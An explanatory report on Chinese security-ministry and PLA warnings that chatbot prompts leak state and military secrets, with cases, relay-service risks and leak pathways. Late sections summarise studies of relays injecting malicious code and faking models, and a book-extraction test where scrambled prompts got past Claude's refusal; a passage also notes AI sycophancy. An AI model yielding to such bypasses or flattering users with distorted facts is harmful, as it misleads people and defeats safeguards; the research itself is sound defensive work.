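# Chinese state warnings that chatbot use leaks military and state secrets

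## What has China's security ministry warned about?

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency, warns officials and researchers that typing or uploading work material into AI chatbots can leak state secrets. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), gives soldiers much the same warning. The ministry illustrates its warnings with a few short accounts of unnamed people. It has not said that a foreign intelligence service obtained the material in any of the accounts that involve an AI tool.

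A generative AI chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, that writes answers to typed questions. It usually runs on the provider's servers, so the provider receives the prompt, meaning whatever the user types, pastes or uploads. The warnings mostly concern public AI tools, which are chatbots and apps run by someone outside the user's organisation and open to anyone on the internet. An approved AI tool is one that an organisation has cleared for its own staff to use with specified kinds of information.

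Chinese law grades state secrets as top secret, secret or confidential. According to Radio Free Asia's *How not to get seduced by foreign spies* (2025), Article 14 of the Law on Safeguarding State Secrets sets out these grades, and Article 15 lets the authorities decide what falls into each. Critics say this discretion makes "endangering state security" an easy charge to bring. It also means that an outsider who reads that a researcher leaked classified information cannot judge how sensitive the information was.

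A rule older than chatbots bars people who handle secrets from putting classified material online or keeping it on a device that connects to the internet. Li Baisong, of the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy, called this a rigid requirement in an interview with the Chinese-language edition of the state-run newspaper Global Times (郭, 2024, *网络安全专家解读办公云文件泄密风险*). Public AI tools are online, so the rule forbids entering secrets into them whether or not a regulation on AI exists. The MSS reminds people that the rule also covers AI writing aids, which a busy person may not think of as "going online".

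### The warnings from 2023 to 2025

The ministry publishes its warnings on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, where it opened an account in July 2023. By 16 November that year, it had published an article there about AI. According to Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023), the ministry listed data theft, cyberattacks, economic disruption, military uses and "data poisoning", which means inserting malicious data into an AI system's training material. According to Cai's report on the same article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, *China's spy agency warns of national security threats from AI technology*, the ministry used ChatGPT as its example of the technology. Both accounts mainly describe AI as a tool for attackers, such as hackers stealing information in bulk, and neither mentions civil servants leaking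 information by using chatbots at work.

On 4 August 2024, the ministry issued what it called an urgent reminder about office shortcuts, covering cloud assistants, small apps that turn photographs of documents into text, work chat groups and AI writing apps. It wrote that some people with access to secrets had entered classified source material into AI writing apps to save time on classified drafts, believing that a fragment of a document could not amount to a leak. The ministry warned that such apps automatically collect what users enter and learn from it, and that foreign intelligence agencies can easily steal the data.

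Readers can check a provider's terms to see whether its app keeps prompts and trains on them, but the ministry cited no incident to support its claim that data is "easily" stolen. It also gave no number, place or date for the staff it described. Li Baisong was more measured in his interview. He mentioned insiders at the service provider, break-ins, and the worry that providers might use files for training. He also thought the authorities should issue more realistic rules so that industry could supply compliant products, because people would keep needing quick ways to share files.

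On 15 October 2024 the ministry went further than its August notice, widening the concern from documents to people. It wrote that AI tools that generate text and conversation can collect and store personal information, and may infer sensitive information from data about individuals who deal with confidential matters. Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns of risks posed by AI* (2024) gives no instance of this happening. A scientist who never pastes classified text into a chatbot might still reveal sensitive information through ordinary questions about travel, equipment or colleagues, if someone collected enough of them. Piecing together harmless-looking details in this way is usually called aggregation.

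The most detailed account of a leak in the series involves a scanning app, not a chatbot. On 21 April 2025 the ministry described a government employee who had used an online scanning app to digitise confidential meeting minutes. The app automatically backed the files up to a cloud account. Attackers got into the account by trying passwords until one worked, and found 127 classified documents that the employee had scanned over three years. The files later spread on foreign social media, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security warns against scanning apps becoming 'enablers'* (2025).

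The scanning app poses the same risk that worries the ministry about chatbots, which is that someone trying to save a few minutes puts a copy of a document on a server the employer does not control. The case is also better evidence than the August 2024 notice, because the ministry gave a count, a period, a method of attack and a place where the files surfaced. It still did not identify the employee, the app or the attackers.

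The ministry publishes regularly about AI, and leaks are only one of its subjects. *China's state security ministry warns AI could become 'hidden weapon' if misused* (Global Times, 2025), dated 16 July, emphasises disinformation and ideological confrontation as well as stolen data. Three weeks later, the ministry warned about false and biased material in training data, according to *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily. The warning against typing secrets into a chatbot came between these two.

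### The case of Xiao Li

The ministry's main example of an AI leak involves a researcher it calls Xiao Li, or "young Li", a name too common in China to identify anyone. Xiao Li worked at a scientific research institute. For convenience, he used an AI app to help write a report and uploaded core data and experimental results without permission. The ministry wrote that this leaked classified information in his field and that he was later "dealt with seriously".

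The ministry's notice dates from July 2025, but its full Chinese text appears in a later repost on the web portal Sina, 新浪网's *某科研机构人员违规使用AI软件导致泄密 国安部最新披露* (2026). The post is dated 14 June 2026 and its headline describes the notice as the ministry's latest disclosure, yet in the text the ministry announces the cases "today (24th)". *China warns public workers against 'showing off' state secrets online* (2025), a dispatch from the French news agency AFP dated Thursday 24 July 2025, reports the same three offenders, with the same surnames and the same mistakes.

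Xiao Li's AI case originally appeared as a minor part of a lecture to new recruits, alongside two leaks that didn't involve AI. Xiao Tian chatted about a classified project at a colleague's home, where a relative overheard and posted about it online. Xiao Jiang photographed the first page of a confidential document and put it on WeChat to show off. Both received formal Party and administrative discipline. The ministry specified no penalty for Xiao Li. It said staff must never process classified information with AI tools on the internet or in any other setting not meant for secrets, and should download AI apps from proper sources to avoid counterfeits.

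### The warnings of 2026

Official attention to the subject increased in June 2026, when the authorities also warned about AI relay services, which pass users' prompts to AI models, often foreign ones. On 11 June, Beijing media carried a notice on "unnoticed" leaks, 千龙网's *警惕“无感”泄密！这几个场景要注意* (2026), which grouped generative AI with smartwatches and with details that foreign agencies can combine from public sources. The notice retold the Xiao Li story and included a broader ban than that of July 2025. Staff were not to enter state secrets, "work secrets" (internal government information below the level of a state secret) or sensitive internal information into any online AI app, whether typed, pasted or attached.

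The Beijing Daily ran a commentary by Du Li the same day. Du argued in 新浪网's *别让AI“树洞”，成为泄密黑洞* (2026) that every paste, upload and click on "agree" gives up some control of one's information, and that once data has entered an AI system, users can hardly tell which tool or step leaked it. The official notices put nearly all the burden on employees, but Du wanted regulators to press companies to set clearer limits on what they do with data.

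A new case followed less than two weeks later. 千龙网's *机关、单位到底能不能用AI？* (2026) carries a text from Baomiguan (保密观), the publicity account of China's secrecy authority, which oversees the protection of state secrets. It describes Xiao Wang, a state agency employee who tried a popular open-source AI tool on an internal document without any security assessment or approval. His computer was open to the public internet by default and had no password. Attackers could enter the internal network, and someone using foreign IP addresses downloaded sensitive files.

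Xiao Wang's leak differed from Xiao Li's because the attackers got in through his own unprotected machine and didn't need to take a prompt from an AI company's servers. He made the mistake while using an AI tool, but a password might have prevented the leak. The secrecy authority concluded that there is no simple yes or no answer to whether government bodies can use AI, and that the task is to mark out forbidden zones and regulate use outside them.

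The most senior statement is an article by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (财新网, 2026) dates it to 13 September 2026, and *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that it appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Chen listed six risks from AI. *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (金融界, 2026) reproduces the passage on data, in which he wrote that foreign intelligence agencies use automated web crawlers, data mining and profiling to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information. He added that some Chinese users lack security awareness and process sensitive information with foreign AI products, and that this had sent domestic data abroad on a large scale. He also mentioned "lobster", the nickname of an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks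 on the user's computer) that became a craze in the first half of 2026. He wrote that such tools have structural flaws that can let outsiders control a device remotely or expose a user's sensitive information.

Chen's emphasis on foreign products is new. The Xiao Li notices did not distinguish between Chinese and American apps, and the difference doesn't matter under the offline rule. "Large scale" also claims much more than the individual cases show, and the passage gives no figure or incident to support it.

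On 8 December 2026 the secrecy authority issued its bluntest warning yet, a picture with a few lines of text. It said nobody may upload, paste or transmit classified content to any AI tool, whether as a file, an image or a voice recording. 钟 (2026) republished the notice for a Fuzhou news site in *警惕涉密信息泄露风险！这些事AI大模型不能做*, and 千龙网's *警惕涉密信息泄露风险！这些事AI大模型不能做* (2026) carried the same words from the news app of the state broadcaster CCTV. Read literally, "any AI tool" would include an approved one on a closed classified network, which the July 2025 wording had left room for. But such a short notice is probably not a change of policy, particularly since the same account had explained in June that the answer was not a plain no.

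### What the cases establish

The record looks fuller than it is because one case was repeated. Xiao Li's case appeared in July 2025, on 11 June 2026, in the Sina repost three days later, and again alongside Xiao Wang on 23 June. None of the 2026 versions gave the original date. Someone following the Chinese news that June could easily have counted three researchers who had leaked secrets through AI apps, when there was only one, whose case was almost a year old. The only other staff in the official record who leaked information through what they typed or uploaded are the unnamed writers in the August 2024 notice.

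The ministry wrote that Xiao Li's upload caused classified information to leak, but did not say who received it. It may know that somebody did, or it may equally count the upload itself as the leak, since the data had by then left the institute's control. The offline rule fits the second reading well. If that reading is right, the case is a real breach of discipline but tells us little about espionage. Xiao Wang's case comes closer to espionage because files went to foreign addresses, but criminals and hobbyists use foreign addresses too, and the secrecy authority did not attribute the download to a spy service.

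The ministry does report foreign recipients elsewhere. On 5 July 2026 it published three cases about outside contractors, in 中国科技网's *外包人员下载核心数据提供给间谍被抓 国安部门披露* (2026). In one, a maintenance worker recruited by a foreign intelligence agency used his remote access to download a large amount of core research data and passed it to the agency before state security officers caught him. For the other two, the ministry cited a case published by the Supreme People's Court and a CCTV report, which readers can check. For the AI cases, it identified no recipient and cited no court or news report. This is only weak evidence that the ministry had no foreign recipient to report. Agencies withhold details for good reasons, and if Du Li is right about how hard these leaks are to trace, investigators may often not know where the data went.

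### Doubts about the motives

Some observers think the campaigns are aimed at least partly at a domestic audience. Guo Min, a former deputy head of a Chinese police station, told Radio Free Asia, a US government-funded broadcaster, that the ministry's publicity was "not real counter-espionage". He argued that counter-espionage rarely needs ordinary people to come forward, and that those with access to secrets have already had extensive security training. He thinks the purpose is to get the public to watch one another. A lawyer from Guangdong, who gave only the surname Mou, attributed the campaigns to competition for funding and powers with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but acknowledged that there might be other reasons.

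The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, criticized the ministry's handling of another case, in which an employee who resented his performance reviews leaked data. It objected that the ministry was treating discontent at work as a security risk. It also argued that Chinese law deliberately leaves the term 核心数据 ("core data") undefined so that officials can stretch its meaning. The ministry used the same term for what Xiao Li uploaded.

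None of these critics was discussing AI. Guo and Mou were reacting to warnings about seductive strangers and holiday gossip. Guo's argument applies poorly to the AI notices, which are aimed mainly at people who do hold secrets. Those trained before chatbots existed may not have been taught that a writing app counts as the internet. His account does fit one detail of the notice about Xiao Li, which ends with a hotline number and a request to report anyone who seems to be collecting sensitive information.

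The ministry does not appear to have answered the critics directly. The closest thing to a reply is a June 2025 article about the US Central Intelligence Agency, which had been advertising for Chinese informants. That campaign is fair evidence that a foreign service wants what Chinese officials know, but not that it looks for this information in chatbot prompts. Li (2025) reported in *State security ministry denounces CIA's recruitment of 'Chinese spies'* that the ministry dismissed the advertisements as a spectacle and accused American agencies of exaggerating outside threats to win more resources. Mou had said something similar about the ministry a few months earlier.

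## What does the Chinese military tell its soldiers about AI apps?

*PLA Daily* tells soldiers that they may use AI apps as long as they keep military information out of them. Like the MSS, the newspaper uses short stories about people it identifies only by surname, but it is more relaxed about the apps themselves. The PLA has been seeking language models for its own use, including models from companies that also run public chatbots.

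### Warnings before chatbots

The army worried about its soldiers' online habits long before chatbots existed. According to *China Tries To Plug The Big Leak* (2010), an article on the military affairs website StrategyPage, new rules that year barred uniformed personnel from blogs, personal websites, social networks and internet cafés. Soldiers could still go online off duty, but not to communicate with people they didn't know.

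On 10 May 2015 *PLA Daily* warned that hackers could use smartwatches, fitness trackers and smart glasses to learn a soldier's location, movements and health. Its example was a soldier from Nanjing who wanted to photograph his comrades with a new smartwatch. Defense One, an American news site, reported the warning in *China Warns Its Soldiers* but doubted that this had happened, because even the best watches rarely had cameras and the soldier's quoted line seemed too convenient. *PLA Daily* announced no ban of its own, but it cited the state secrecy authority's view that soldiers who used connected wearables were breaking security rules.

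Li Jing reported in *Chinese military warned not give away 'secrets' on social media* that WeChat was also a concern, because serving officers had joined groups set up by retired soldiers, whom the army no longer controlled. In August 2016 *PLA Daily* described an army group that let soldiers use live-streaming apps only on leave, and only if they revealed neither secrets nor their identities.

In early 2017 the newspaper turned to takeaway and ride-hailing apps. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Army Tells Soldiers Not to Use Takeout Apps* retells the newspaper's story of a soldier who ordered a meal to the gate of his base. An officer on patrol made the courier delete the soldier's details and reported the case. The courier already knew where the base was, so the longer-lasting leak was probably the app company's record of the order, which deleting the details from the courier's phone may not have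 removed.

Such warnings continued into the chatbot era. In November 2024 the navy cautioned its younger personnel about online dating scams and gambling, according to Dawn's *China warns soldiers against online dating* (2024). On 13 June 2026 *PLA Daily* ran a sailor's story that involved no apps, Wang Jie's *唠家常别忘绷紧“保密弦”* (2026). A woman selling drinks outside Wang's camp asked where the big vehicles went before dawn, and whether a tall comrade she hadn't seen lately had left the service. Wang and his comrades realised that the vendors could gradually work out the unit's routine, and they told the security department. The unit moved the vendors on. It also stocked its own shop better and built a parcel room with smart lockers, so that sailors had less reason to deal with strangers.

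### The soldier who wanted a training plan

*PLA Daily* applied the same reasoning to chatbots four weeks later, on 11 July 2026. *莫让“AI帮手”成泄密缺口* ("Don't let the 'AI helper' become a leak") (He Jialong and Chen Xin, 2026) describes a soldier called Xiao Lin. Xiao Lin serves in the southern region of Guangxi with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the PLA.

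Lin's results in some training subjects had stopped improving, so during a break he decided to ask an AI app on his phone for help. He planned to enter the training course's requirements, the assessment rules and his own weak points, because he assumed that a more detailed question would get a more precise answer. When he asked a comrade whether he should add anything else, his platoon leader noticed and stopped him.

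The platoon leader pointed to two phrases on the screen, one about the standards for a 5-kilometre armed cross-country run and the other about the detailed rules for grading the assessment. He said that someone who put Lin's questions together might work out how hard the unit trained and what standards it had to meet. Lin was alarmed and went to delete the app, but the platoon leader told him there was no need, because AI was "our helper" too. He said Lin could ask about methods and principles as long as he left out anything related to the military.

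The platoon leader suggested asking how to build explosive power for running with a load, or how to breathe during a 5-kilometre run. Lin later also asked how to improve his running rhythm. Any keen amateur could ask these questions without revealing the forbidden details, such as what the unit trains for, how it grades its soldiers and where one of them falls short. Lin lost little by leaving those details out, since advice on breathing doesn't depend on the army's marking scheme, and his results reportedly improved. The platoon leader's advice would be less help to a soldier who wanted a chatbot to draft a duty roster or diagnose a fault in a vehicle, because the chatbot would need the military details to answer.

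The rule also covers more than state secrets. The platoon leader's term, 涉军信息, means "military-related information", and nothing in the story indicates that the running standards were classified. This makes the rule easy to follow, because a soldier only has to decide whether a detail concerns the army and doesn't need to know its classification.

Lin later told his story at a class on secrecy. His unit uses online military learning platforms to teach soldiers which questions they can ask AI, and it has issued an "AI safe-use" reminder card. The card lists ten things to think about before using AI and ten to check before entering anything. Many of the unit's companies also have AI safety monitors (宣传员, closer to "publicists"), who remind their comrades of the rules during training and daily life. Lin became one of them. The article doesn't mention monitors inspecting phones.

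Nothing leaked, because the platoon leader stepped in before Lin sent the question. The story is good evidence of how the army wants soldiers to behave, but not of how often they leak anything. It is also suspiciously neat, since Lin errs, repents and ends up teaching others, and readers can't check it or the smartwatch story.

The harm is uncertain too. The US Army publishes the scoring tables for its fitness test, so a running standard is not obviously secret. A particular unit's weaknesses would interest an adversary more, but one soldier's slow run reveals little about them. The platoon leader's argument holds only if someone collects many such prompts and connects them to the unit, and the article gives no sign that anyone had done so.

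### The September commentary and the rules it cites

*PLA Daily* returned to the subject on 14 September 2026, the first day of China's annual cybersecurity publicity week. In *筑牢智能时代的网络安全防线*, Zhang Yuqing (2026) wrote that trivial information, disclosed unintentionally, can become a leak once someone combines and analyses it. Zhang called cybersecurity one of the most complex and serious security problems facing the whole military and attributed many lapses to a lack of awareness.

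Zhang criticised soldiers who think cybersecurity only means preventing leaks and that obeying the bans is enough, those who put development ahead of protection, and those who regard security as a job for specialists. The first criticism fits a case like Lin's, since a list of bans is unlikely to cover every question a soldier might ask about his fitness. But Zhang was writing about everything soldiers do online, and named rumours, polluted data and deepfakes as AI problems without mentioning typing information into a chatbot.

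Zhang wrote that troops should make good use of AI while keeping it safe, without crossing the line or losing control. A leader of Lin's unit had said this in almost the same words in July. Both were probably repeating an official formula, which would make permission to use AI army policy and not just one platoon leader's opinion.

Zhang cited two sets of military rules, the Military Secrecy Regulations and the "ten prohibitions" on online leaks, without quoting either. The PLA does not appear to have published the full texts, so outsiders can't tell whether they mention AI or how they would apply to a prompt like Lin's. What is public is the framework around them:

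- The Law on Safeguarding State Secrets, in the version that took effect on 1 May 2024, defines a state secret as a matter of national security and interests that only certain people may know for a certain time. It also calls for secrecy work to make the reasonable use of information easier. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes their detailed secrecy rules under this law.
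- The PLA's Internal Affairs Regulations have a section on secrecy and another on managing the use of mobile phones and the internet. This is a trial version from 2018, which later rules may have replaced, but it fits the story of a soldier with a phone in his break.
- Ten government and military departments issued 30 articles on spreading military information online, in force since 1 March 2025, according to Jiang (2025), in *China unveils rules on dissemination of military information*. These rules concern what people circulate on the internet, so they may not cover a private question to a chatbot.

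### The army's own language models

The PLA wants language models for itself. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and found it seeking AI for uses including command, surveillance and targeting. Interest in the Chinese company DeepSeek followed. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on its models. They acknowledged that this was a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to its rival, Alibaba's Qwen.

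Two committees of the US House of Representatives published more recent evidence in a joint report on 20 November 2026. Their investigation was mainly about American companies using Chinese models, according to the press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The two Republican chairmen want tighter limits on that use, and the report's foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees therefore have a reason to emphasise military links, but their evidence on purchasing comes from the PLA's own notices. The Indian news agency IANS summarised these notices in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The table adds an earlier notice from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access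 to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

| Date of notice | Models | What the PLA wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM, from the company Zhipu | A model to run on a military office network and adapt locally | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range (a training ground for computer attack and defence) in Anhui province | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
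| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions, running locally | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A military cyber range | IANS |

The last notice came out one day before *PLA Daily* published Lin's story. In it, the PLA sought "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", phrases that also appeared in the Anhui notice of March 2025, so it may have been advertising the same project again or copying its own wording. All these documents record what the military wanted to buy. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

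The May notice explains how the PLA can warn soldiers about AI apps and still want the models behind them. The models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numerical values each model learned in training, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A soldier's question to DeepSeek's public app goes to the company, but if the army runs a DeepSeek model on a network with no internet connection, the question stays on that network. A model can therefore be an approved AI tool on a base computer even though the phone app that uses it is a public AI tool.

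Chinese researchers have tried this approach for the kind of office writing that the MSS warned about in August 2024. In *大语言模型在军队信息服务工作中应用探索* (2025), they used ChatGLM2-6B, a Tsinghua University model small enough to run on a single computer, to help troops turn specialised military content into news items and official documents. They built a dataset of more than 500 examples from public military news, so they didn't need secret documents to prepare the model.

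*PLA Daily* has other reservations about AI. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 it warned about models that distort facts to suit a user's biases. It has also argued that AI can't replace human commanders and that the PLA prefers an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to DT Next, an Indian newspaper. These articles concern whether commanders can rely on a model's answers, rather than what its provider might learn from their questions. *PLA Daily* still wants the army to use AI under human control.

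The warnings are therefore against putting military information into tools that the army doesn't control. They don't rule out AI, or even every use of public AI tools, since Lin's platoon leader told him to keep the app. The PLA is less cautious with its own information when it needs suppliers. Probasco and colleagues called its published requests "strikingly explicit" about sensitive capabilities in space, cyber and other fields, and thought the PLA was probably trying to reach companies it doesn't usually work with. An army can reasonably decide to reveal some information in exchange for better technology, a decision that a soldier has no authority to make on his own. Still, foreign analysts can probably learn far more from the PLA's public tenders than they would from Lin's running times.

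Neither the July article nor the September commentary mentions an approved chatbot that soldiers could use instead. The navy unit with the curious drinks seller gave its sailors a better shop and parcel lockers, whereas Lin's unit gave him a reminder card, and he went back to the public app.

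## How can a chatbot prompt expose a secret?

When a researcher like Xiao Li pastes a paragraph of an unpublished report into a chatbot on his phone, the text travels over the mobile network to the provider, sometimes through an intermediary. The provider's computers run the text through the model, return an answer and usually keep a copy of both. If the provider trains on its customers' chats, the text may also influence a later model. An outsider could obtain the text at any of these points, but each would require a different failure.

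| Where the paragraph is | Who could read it there | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Whoever controls the phone or made the app | The user installs a counterfeit app or loses the phone |
| On the network | Network operators, and anyone who has broken into their equipment | The app sends text or files without encryption |
| At a relay service | The relay's operator | Nothing, because a relay normally handles prompts in readable form |
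| On the provider's servers | Staff with access, and courts or governments that can compel them | An employee abuses that access, or an authority demands the data |
| In stored chats | Hackers, or anyone who comes across an open database | The provider protects its storage badly, or the user publishes the chat by mistake |
| In a later model | Other users of that model | The provider trains on the chat, the model memorises the passage and someone gets the model to repeat it |

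### On the phone and across the network

In an August 2024 interview with Global Times, Li Baisong of Antiy distinguished between data exposed in transit and data exposed in the cloud. He said that some businesses keep and analyse network traffic to build profiles of users, and that criminals now do the same. He also said that foreign intelligence agencies prioritise breaking into telecoms operators, and named a system run by the US National Security Agency. Common chat tools encrypt messages but often send attachments unencrypted to save resources, so anyone who captures the traffic can rebuild the files.

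Li was discussing office and messaging apps. The large chatbot services normally encrypt the whole connection, so an eavesdropper would learn that someone had used the chatbot but not what they typed. This protection ends at the provider, which has to decrypt the text to process it. Li also pointed out that a file-transfer service creates extra ways to reach a file, because a lost phone or stolen login may be enough to open it. The same is true of a chat history that the user can open on several devices.

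Li suggested sending a company's internal information as encrypted email attachments. His call for compliant tools that suit the way people work applies at least as well to chatbots, since an employee with a good approved AI tool has less reason to try a public one.

Encryption does not protect a prompt typed into a counterfeit app, because the text goes straight into the attacker's program. In February 2025, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center reported Android malware posing as the DeepSeek app. The malware could intercept text messages and copy contacts, and with that access it could presumably copy prompts too.

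### The relay-service warning

An AI relay service puts another business, or sometimes just a person, between the user and the model. On 8 June 2026 the MSS published a notice about these services, which the state news agency Xinhua carried in full. The ministry described a relay as a middleman that brings many AI companies' models together on one platform. It acknowledged that users get Chinese and foreign models through one account, often below the official price, and can pay with ordinary Chinese payment services. It said they can also get round restrictions on network access, official authorisation and sending data abroad.

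The ministry listed four dangers:

- Relays keep the data that users submit. Some lack proper encryption and controls, and some secretly hold on to data and resell it to AI companies for training.
- Some pass off cheap models as expensive ones or cut the computing power, which makes the answers unreliable.
- Some contain backdoors, through which criminals can plant malicious code, steal account keys and cloud credentials, or take control of the user's device.
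- Some send users' input abroad without the security assessment that Chinese law requires. This could expose personal information, trade secrets and even state secrets.

The ministry credited relays with filling a gap in the market and didn't tell people to stop using them. It advised users to choose authorised platforms, remove sensitive details from project material before sharing it, change their access keys regularly and turn off data-sharing functions they don't need. It said anyone who noticed strange charges or a sudden account ban should stop using the service, change keys, scan for viruses and keep the evidence. The ministry also mentioned the internet regulator's nationwide clean-up of AI apps and gave its own hotline for reporting relays that steal state secrets. It wrote that leaks and resale of data happen from time to time, but cited no case.

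The advice to choose an authorised platform is hard to follow for the models that many developers want most. Jiang (2026) pointed out in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, officially supports users in mainland China. Sending data abroad is also a normal part of using a foreign model, because the prompt has to reach the model wherever it runs.

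### What researchers found when they tested relays

A relay operator can read a prompt without breaking any encryption. Encryption protects each connection separately, and the relay decrypts the request before forwarding it over the next connection, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains.

The best evidence that some operators abuse this position comes from Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They then exposed bait to the relays, including login credentials for Amazon's cloud service that they monitored. Seventeen relays touched the credentials, nine inserted malicious code, and one took cryptocurrency using the researchers' private key.

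The count for the credentials is about 4% of the relays, but it includes only operators who took the bait. It would miss an operator who quietly copied a paragraph of research data. Liu and colleagues also showed that honest relays can pass traffic to dishonest ones. They set up weakly protected decoys and received traffic that included 99 credentials from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user may therefore trust a relay whose operator doesn't know where the prompts end up.

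Wu and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested 20 relays and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 answers. However, they generally chose relays with English-language sites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and they sent harmless requests from the United States. Cheap relays on Chinese marketplaces may behave differently. The test also couldn't detect whether relays stored conversations, because a relay can return an unaltered answer and still keep a copy.

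The ministry's claim that relays resell data is plausible but unproven. Qian (2026) found in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that access to Claude was on sale for as little as a tenth of the official price. Several Chinese developers have said that operators use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. But Qian wrote that systematic harvesting and sale of the logs "remains unverified".

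The evidence for the ministry's complaint about fake models is firmer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 model connections at three unofficial services, and 45.83% failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. They also found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, most of them by researchers in places such as China. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, so a researcher can hardly rely on any promise they make to delete data.

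*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running relays inside sealed areas of a processor, which might prevent the operator from reading the traffic, but the AI provider would still receive the paragraph.

### The provider, its staff and its government

Providers do look at how particular customers use their models. On 10 June 2026, two days after the relay notice, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, a report on two groups of ChatGPT accounts that it had banned and thought probably came from China. The report concerns covert propaganda, and OpenAI wasn't looking for Chinese state secrets, but its staff could examine activity on Chinese users' accounts and could have read a secret typed into one of them.

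Courts can also obtain stored chats. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) lists legal proceedings among the ways other people get access to conversations. In May 2025, a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as evidence, including ones users had deleted. Users therefore could not count on a sensitive chat being gone after they deleted it. The obligation ended that September and did not cover business customers on OpenAI's Enterprise plan.

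Americans have a similar worry about Chinese chatbots. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* (2025) warns that the Chinese Communist Party has the authority to access data held by companies based in China. DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it stores data in China, according to *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025). The Canadian security company Feroot found code in DeepSeek's web login that pointed to China Mobile, a state-owned operator. Two academics confirmed that the code was there, but nobody saw data go to China Mobile in tests from North America.

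Such concerns have led several governments to ban their staff from using DeepSeek. For a Chinese official, the same facts make DeepSeek safer than ChatGPT, at least for keeping secrets from foreign governments. This evidence includes no case of a government taking a state secret from a provider's chat records.

### Stored chats that become public

Leaks of stored chats are much better documented, and some require no hacking. In October 2026, the press reported that the news site Cybernews had found an open online storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a service that gives access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026). The files also included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats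 and 17.6M Files* (2026). Nobody confirmed that anyone malicious had found the folder.

Less than 1% of the files were chat logs, but a thief could quickly search every log for a project name or a secrecy marking. An aggregator also sits between the user and the model, as a relay does. The 302.ai leak therefore supports the ministry's claim about badly protected user data better than anything in the ministry's own notice.

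Model developers make similar mistakes. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chats. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz alerted the company. NSFOCUS's *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis* counts five major leaks involving language models in January and February 2025. The leaked data included chat histories and login credentials.

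Users sometimes publish chats themselves. In July 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google searches because people sharing them had ticked a box that made them discoverable, and some had evidently not understood what this meant. Anyone using a search engine could have found a secret in one of these chats. OpenAI removed the option.

### Can a model repeat what a user typed?

In August 2024, China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) claimed that AI apps learn from what users enter and that spies can easily steal it. This conflates storage, training and theft. A provider stores a user's text when it keeps a copy, and trains on it when it uses that copy to adjust a later model. A thief can take the stored copy whether or not the provider has trained on it. Training exposes the text only if someone gets the later model to repeat it.

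Models can repeat long passages of their training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply matched the book closely enough, they kept asking for more and measured how much of the book the model reproduced nearly word for word.

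Given the plain request, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel and Grok 3 returned 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers had tried 258 scrambled versions of the instruction, then returned 95.8%. GPT-4.1 returned only 4% after 5,179 attempts. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less.

A paragraph that one researcher pasted once is much harder to extract. Models memorise text more readily when it recurs in their training data, and many copies and quotations of Harry Potter circulate online. The method also begins with the book's real opening words, so a spy would already need part of the secret to get the rest. Ahmed and colleagues mention earlier attacks in which repetitive strings of text made ChatGPT release training data. Those attackers had little control over what came out, so they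 would have struggled to find a particular document.

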